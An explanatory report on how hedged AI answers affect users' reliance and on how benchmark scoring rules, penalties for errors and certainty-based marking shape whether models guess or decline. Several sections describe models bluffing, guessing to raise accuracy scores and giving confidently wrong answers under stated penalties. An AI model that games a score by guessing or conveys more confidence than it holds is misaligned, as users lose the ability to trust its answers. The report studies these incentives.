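The hedges account for only half of the drop from 78% to 36%. The description alone accounts for the first 21 points, because it let people compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for. Adding hedges lowered the figure by another 21 points, a reduction that only just reached statistical significance. Comparing the second and third rows of the table therefore isolates the effect of hedging.

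The AI's high error rate also affects these results. Someone who accepted nothing would have made 64 good decisions in 100, more than the people in the first, second and fourth rows, but would never have finished the puzzle. If the AI had been right more often, there would also have been fewer errors for hedges to help people catch.

### Why the difference lies in the placing

Comparing the third and fourth groups separates the effect of where a hedge falls from the effect of how it sounds. Both groups read the same exact descriptions and the same kind of hedge, in messages of nearly equal length, and had similar numbers of hedged moves (36 and 42). Participants also rated the AI's confidence about equally, at 58.5 out of 100 with the well-placed hedges and 56.6 with the others. If a doubtful tone alone made people usefully careful, both groups should have improved.

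Hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty did much worse than hedges placed on known errors. When the hedges marked known errors, people accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When they followed the model's uncertainty, the difference was only 10 points. It was 21 points for people who had the description and no hedges, so hedges based on the model's uncertainty may have done worse than no hedges, but that shortfall could be due to chance.

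The researchers chose which moves to hedge differently for the two groups. For the third group, they used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the fourth, they separately asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added a hedge if its probabilities were spread over many pieces.

This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. So 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, but so were about 64% of all the moves, and hedging at random would have done almost as well. On the study's moves, the model's stated probability for the piece it had placed had an AUROC of only 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones, so its hedges were close to random.

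Participants still took the hedges seriously. When the model hedged a wrong move, acceptance was 41%, compared with 57% among people who read the same descriptions without hedges. When it hedged a right move, acceptance was 49% instead of 87%, so there the hedges misled people. Acceptance of unhedged errors was slightly higher than it was without any hedging, at 62% compared with 56%, perhaps because a message without a hedge looks safer when others have one. Neither the large drop on right moves nor this small rise had its own significance test, so they are better treated as clues to the mechanism than as firm findings.

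Well-placed hedges also seem to have made people less likely to accept wrong moves that had no hedge. People who saw these hedges accepted 37% of such moves, compared with 51% among people who saw no hedges at all. The wording of the moves can't explain the difference, because they were unhedged in both groups. Hedges on other moves may have made participants more cautious.

The third group's hedges were placed using the answer key, which no real system has, so that group shows what perfect precision could achieve. The fourth group shows what happens with almost no precision, and a better model would fall somewhere between the two. In a separate test of GPT-5.5 on images of the board, hedging whenever its uncertainty was above the median would have flagged 68% of its wrong placements, but also 41% of its right ones. Participants in the main experiment judged recorded games, so their choices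 had no effect on what the AI did next. In a live game, asking for a more exact description might have rescued some of the moves they declined.

Other experiments found the same pattern as the fourth group. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with an AI's help. The researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied its answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in some versions, but they generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more right ones.

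### The wording of a hedge

People penalize human advisers more for saying "I'm not sure, but" than for stating a probability. The best-known test of this wording in an AI is *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, by Kim, Liao and others (2024). Later papers agree that first-person doubt made participants in that study less confident in the model's answers and less willing to accept them, but they disagree about whether it helped. Wu and colleagues write that it reduced reliance on wrong answers, while Poelitz and colleagues write that it did not improve accuracy. Rejecting more wrong answers normally raises accuracy unless people also reject right ones or replace the AI's errors with their own. Poelitz and colleagues' summary is therefore weak evidence that first-person hedges don't work.

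There is less evidence on impersonal wording. In addition to their work on reward models, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. The rate was 4% for both "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". The pronoun made no visible difference at this level of doubt, but both phrases also contain "maybe", which may have masked its effect.

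People relied on answers much more often when the wording was slightly more confident. They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and on "I am sure it's" 84% of the time. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between "pretty sure" and "sure" is large enough to take seriously. If a developer uses a mild hedge to get users to check a reference book, half of them may not check it, while a strong hedge may send nearly everybody to the book, including those who already had the right answer.

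How much users rely on a hedged answer can also depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants read hard geography questions, half in each language, followed by only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Japanese-English bilinguals relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English, while the French and German groups relied on them about equally in both of their languages.

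One explanation is that Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. But the participants also relied more on strengtheners in Japanese (79%, compared with 66% in English), and frequent hedging doesn't obviously explain that. The result is also surprising because Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most confident phrases than speakers of other languages did. The two studies used different people and phrases, but together they suggest that how confident an answer sounds to people may not predict what they will do.

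Rathi and colleagues estimate what they call overreliance risk by multiplying models' error rates by people's rates of reliance. In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strengthened answers were wrong and people relied on 66.3% of strengthened openings, which gives a risk of 7.5%. For Japanese, the risk is 11.7%. The experiment didn't measure reliance on actual wrong answers, because participants saw only the openings and had no chance to notice that an answer looked odd. The error rates come from a different set of questions. The figures also apply only to strengthened answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese, so they don't establish that Japanese speakers accept more errors overall.

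### Feedback and stakes

Users could in principle learn from experience how much to rely on a particular model's hedges. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on finding out the right answers. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for one of two options. The AI's early advice was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers then measured how often the AI persuaded participants on the last question.

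When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two rates. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. In a comparison with human advisers, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

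Jones and colleagues did not test hedges, but learning to interpret a hedge is harder than learning whether an assistant is reliable, because the user has to track hedged and plain answers separately. If people can't tell without feedback that an assistant is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice that its "I think" is uninformative. The experiments on hedging gave participants little chance to learn what the hedges meant. Wu and colleagues gave no feedback, and Warren and colleagues gave it only after the single reply each participant saw.

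High stakes make people warier, but not more attentive to expressed confidence. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment rated medical replies as less accurate (3.60) than replies about gardening (3.73) or physics (3.75). The difference in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence replies was about the same for all three subjects. In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% considered it important to know when an AI was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions. People want hedges more on medical questions, but the experiment gives no sign that they use them more there. Its stakes were imaginary, however, and a patient about to take a drug might pay more attention to how confident the answer was.

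### Whether the user can check

Even a well-placed hedge can make a decision worse if it leads a user to reject an answer without having a better one. Answerer C, from the section on scoring rules, was right on 16 of the 40 answers it hedged. A user who can't look these up, and whose own guesses would be right 25% of the time, would get only 10 right by overruling C, so that user should keep the hedged answers.

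This may explain some of the disappointing results. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and others in which people accepted an AI's advice more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedges were easier to use in the puzzle, where participants knew which piece they wanted and could ask for more detail. Someone asking a chatbot a medical question lacks that advantage unless they consult a doctor or a good reference.

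Nearly 95% of respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey said they verified some of a chatbot's answers, usually by searching online or reading its sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. Several of the eight interviewees wanted sources alongside any confidence rating, so they could judge for themselves why it was high or low. One admitted skipping the sources when in a hurry. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* adds that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they support the claim poorly.

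The content of an answer can also make it easier to check. The exact descriptions in the puzzle did this, even though the AI sounded just as confident as before. Similarly, a chatbot that names the edition of the guideline it is quoting gives the user a detail to compare with what they already know.

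## Tests that state the cost of a wrong answer

When users can't check an answer, they may be better off with "I don't know" than with a guess. But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is unsure when the Seven Years' War began therefore loses nothing by guessing a year, and it might gain a point.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that when wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, some guess has a higher expected score than declining, however unsure the model is. If some answer on a finite list earns the point, the model must give at least one of them a chance above zero, so guessing that answer has a positive expected score. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday expects 1/365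 of a point from a random date and nothing from "I don't know".

### When an answer is worth the risk

Testers can change the best policy by deducting marks for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This value is the abstention threshold, t. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 1/2, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Ordinary marking has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and guessing always gives a better expected score than abstaining.

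If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a model with 60% confidence in a date should answer when the penalty for an error is 1 point, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When the penalty is 3 points, its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should decline.

Penalties for wrong answers benefit only answerers who know which of their answers are doubtful. Answerers C and D, from the section on scoring rules, each get 70 of 100 questions right and hedge on 40 answers. C is right on 16 of those 40 and D on 28. The table shows what they would score if they declined the questions they hedged on.

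| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Either, answering everything | C, declining the 40 | D, declining the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 54 | 42 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 48 | 24 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 36 | −12 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 0 | −120 |

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, declining already raises C's score but lowers D's, because the answers D withholds are right as often as the ones it gives. With a penalty of 3, D does best by declining every question and scoring 0. With a penalty of 9, C can only break even, because even its confident answers are right just 90% of the time.

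Testers can also give partial credit for declining to answer instead of deducting marks for errors. A scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for an error creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3. Subtracting 0.75 from each mark and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

Kalai and colleagues' main proposal is an open rubric, their term for a marking scheme printed in the question. A model can't take account of a penalty that the tester applies only afterwards. If the question states the penalty for a wrong answer, the model can adjust how readily it guesses from one test to the next.

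### What popular benchmarks reward

To see how common right-or-wrong marking is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, mostly as these stood in June 2025. The ten included tests of graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (SWE-bench) and expert knowledge in many fields (HLE). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to replies that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as factual errors. An honest refusal could therefore score lower than an answer with factual errors.

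The review covers only ten tests, and the selection is now fairly old. One leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and another belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests do accept "I don't know" as correct. But the ten were among the tests developers reported when releasing models, so they probably influenced training choices. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few separate tests of uncertainty is not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

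Results from two OpenAI models show how much ordinary accuracy depends on willingness to guess. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without a marking scheme and then with an instruction to make their best guess because errors carried no penalty.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
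| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini looked more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its earlier, lower score had reflected caution rather than less knowledge.

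The caution was also justified. When GPT-5-mini could choose whether to answer, 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but the share of questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points. About one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so a user would have lost little by not seeing them.

### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the marking scheme affects which error-reducing techniques look worth adopting. Their example was a simple consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice and compares the answers. If they agree, it gives the first one. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know".

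They ran the check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, again with SimpleQA. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. For the second column of results, the researchers deducted a point for each error without telling the models beforehand that they would.

| Model | No scheme stated, no penalty | No scheme stated, penalty of 1 | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
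|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary marking. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its errors (the first column minus the second) fell from 28% of questions to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two errors for every right answer lost.

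Once the researchers stated the scheme, the check improved every model's score with or without a penalty, but for different reasons. The penalty alone made the check worthwhile, since scores also rose in the second column, where the models didn't know about the penalty. With a stated penalty of zero, declining would have been pointless, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from a different procedure and doesn't show that declining can improve accuracy.

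Stating the penalty had a clearer benefit. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without announcing it and 0.22 when they announced it. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models could at least partly adjust how often they answered.

The four models generally declined more questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they still gave too many wrong answers. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. To score above zero with a penalty of 3, a model has to be right on more than 75% of the questions it answers.

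Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. A model might also correctly estimate that it has a 60% chance of being right but fail to apply the 75% rule, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. The check raised scores at these penalties too, which suggests that the models had some usable information about their errors. Disagreement between two answers revealed uncertainty that the models had not acted on when they answered once.

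The experiment used one question set and default settings, and the researchers did not design it to compare the four models. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. Their argument about incentives follows from the arithmetic of the marking schemes, so it doesn't depend on these results.

### How human exams handle guessing

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but usually too few to discourage an educated guess. For many years the American SAT took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on questions with five options. With L at 0.25, the threshold is 20%, the same as the chance of guessing right at random, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. Students who could rule out even one option had a 25% chance and should have guessed. Penalties of 3 or 9 make answering worthwhile only for someone who is fairly sure.

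Even a small penalty for wrong answers changes what an exam measures. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), the economist Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT history tests. When there was no penalty, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although both groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored lower.

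Coffman (formerly Baldiga) and Klinowski also found this pattern in a test with real consequences, Chile's national university entrance exam (*The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, 2020). When Chile dropped the penalty for wrong answers, the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank by 70%.

The same problem can arise with language models, even if they have no feelings about risk. Training can make one model decline questions readily and another answer nearly all of them, as with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. A penalty for wrong answers then rewards trained caution as well as knowledge and awareness of error. Stating the penalty reduces this problem only if models follow the rule. Baldiga's participants knew the rule, and some still skipped questions they should have answered.

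In certainty-based marking, students answer each question and mark how certain they are, which gives them another choice besides just answering or leaving a blank. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed it for medical students in the 1990s.

| Certainty | Right | Wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
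| Middle | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The bands follow from the expected marks, which are p for low certainty, 4p − 2 for middle and 9p − 6 for high, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The first two are equal at p = 2/3, and the last two at p = 0.8. An unsure student can still answer at low certainty without risking marks, and the examiner learns that the answer was a guess. As with the Brier score, students who honestly report doubt earn fewer marks when they are right but lose fewer when they are wrong.

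### Benchmarks that penalise errors

Some developers and testing companies already deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that added 1 point for a right answer and subtracted 1 for a wrong one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the same penalty in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, argues that tests based on accuracy are probably one reason leading models still state falsehoods.

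The main measure is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Declining costs nothing, so the abstention threshold is 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right.

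In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The gap between the two implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not get 21% fully right, so its hallucination rate was about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

In April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index* listed a best accuracy of 57%, from GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, from Grok 4.20. Those scores came from an earlier version of the test. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the best accuracy has probably improved by more than the 22-point difference between the two lists.

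A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. The two measures can also favor opposite choices. Answering at 60% confidence raises the expected net score, but a model that always does so will often be wrong where it could have declined, which raises its hallucination rate. Fable 5.2's high hallucination rate is therefore compatible with sensible guessing under a 50% threshold.

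With the same results, 79% right and 12% wrong, Fable 5.2 would score 43 if each wrong answer lost 3 points and about −29 if each lost 9. It might do better if the prompt stated the larger penalty, since it could then decline more questions.

Longer work needs a different kind of penalty because a single document can contain hundreds of claims. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every requirement.

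### What developers ask of their models

Users almost never tell a chatbot how much an error would harm them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that tests without a stated scoring scheme are closer to ordinary use. A model could take a stated penalty into account perfectly in a test and go back to bluffing in conversation. GPT-5-mini's behaviour changed a great deal with the instructions, so its score under a stated scheme is a poor guide to what it does without one.

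When nobody states a threshold, the developer's training determines the model's default. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, but neither company's rules on uncertainty, as described here, set a numerical threshold.

According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking fits any penalty above zero for a wrong answer, and so any confidence threshold for answering between 0% and 100%. Both a model that declined whenever it was less than 95% sure and one that answered when only 10% sure could satisfy it.

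The first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a finer ranking that included hedges, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues proposed the same order for reward models, but without the "no answer" option. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

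Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, puts more emphasis on matching words to belief. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". Both needless hedging and bluffing break this rule. Unlike a ranking of outcomes, the rule applies even when the answer turns out to be right. The document also rejects help that hedges everything and calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice".

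These documents describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Testers can check a model's default behaviour by asking questions without mentioning a penalty for wrong answers, then scoring the answers under several penalties. They can then ask again with each penalty stated and see whether the model adjusts. The two tests measure different skills, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

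OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows developers and users to override some defaults. A company that builds a medical service on a chatbot could therefore put an error penalty in its standing instructions, so patients wouldn't have to. Given the results with penalties of 3 and 9, however, the model might not follow it closely enough.

### Choosing the penalty

The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false figure for a lift's capacity. For the lift, overstating the capacity is also more dangerous than understating it. A single value of L penalizes all these errors equally.

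The choice of penalty can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, another gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and both decline the rest. With no penalty for wrong answers, the second model wins by 60 to 30. If each wrong answer loses one point, both score 25. If each loses three points, the first model wins by 15 to −45. Someone checking a drug dose should therefore choose the first model, while someone preparing for a quiz should choose the second.

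Stating the penalty makes this disagreement less serious. The tester doesn't need to find one correct penalty, because the same model can take the test at several and try to adapt to each. The gap between the cautious model and the bold one may narrow if the cautious one guesses well when errors carry no penalty and the bold one declines to answer when the penalty is high. A model that adapts perfectly could be the best choice at every penalty, while one with a fixed habit of guessing or declining suits only some users. Reporting a separate score for each penalty would show this better than an average.

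An unstated penalty is still useful for testing whether an AI can judge that a question about a lift calls for more care than one about an acronym, which a test can't measure if the penalty is stated. But testers would first have to agree on how serious each error is.

### A mark for "I would guess"

A scheme that classes every reply as right, wrong or a refusal has no suitable category for "I would guess 1756". Kalai and colleagues admit that their scheme is deliberately simple, and say it would be desirable to adapt tests to handle such wording. If graders treat the reply as an ordinary answer, the hedge doesn't affect the score. If they treat it as a refusal, they ignore a date that might be right.

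Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard warnings of low confidence, so refusing to give a doubtful answer may protect them better than hedging it. But refusing also withholds the answer from users who could have checked it, and users rate refusals poorly. Whether the protection is worth that loss depends on how likely the answer is to be right and what the user can do with it.

Graders can score a hedged guess by adding two marks to the scheme:

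| Answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | −1 |
| Hedged | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Declined | 0 | 0 |

The training reward of Damani and colleagues would give these same marks if a plain answer meant 100% confidence and a hedge meant 50%. The marks also follow the order of OpenAI's 2024 ranking.

If the chance of being right is p, a plain answer has an expected score of 2p − 1, a hedged answer has p − 0.25, and declining scores 0. Declining is therefore best below 25%, hedging from 25% to 75%, and a plain answer above 75%. At 50%, a hedged answer has an expected score of 0.25 and the other two choices have 0, so a model scores best on average by giving its guess and marking it as a guess.

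The next table applies the extra marks to C and D again, and to A, who never hedges, and B, who always does. A plain error loses 1 mark throughout.

| Answerer | Hedge treated as a plain answer | Hedge treated as declining | Hedge scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 48 | 54 |
| D | 40 | 24 | 42 |

Ignoring the hedges makes all four look the same. Treating hedges as refusals credits C for its well-placed doubts but not for the 16 hedged answers that were right. The separate marks give credit for both and rank the four in the same order as the Brier score.

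Testers can adjust the confidence levels at which a model should decline, hedge or answer plainly to suit the stakes. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point when right and loses L when wrong, a hedged answer earns a when right and loses b when wrong, and declining scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, hedging beats declining when p is above b/(a + b), and a plain answer beats a hedged one when p is above (L − b)/(1 − a + L − b). For medical questions, a tester might set a and b to 0.8 and L to 2.6. The model should then decline below 50%, hedge between 50% and 90%, and answer plainly only above 90%.

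The scheme works only if the model and the grader use the same definition of a hedge. The instructions could require one phrase, such as "I would guess", for every answer in the middle band. An automated judge would then not have to decide whether "probably" or "as far as I know" expresses enough doubt, and a model could not get the smaller penalty by adding an ambiguous qualifier. But the test would measure how well a model uses an assigned phrase, which may not reflect how it hedges in ordinary conversation.

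Testers can also estimate a model's confidence without interpreting hedges, by asking the same question under several stated penalties. If the model answers when an error loses 1 point but declines when it loses 3, its choices imply a confidence between 50% and 75%. Testers could then compare that range with how often such answers are right to see whether the model's thresholds match its accuracy. This takes several runs per question, and testers would need to average over many questions because random variation could make a model answer at a high penalty after declining at a lower one.
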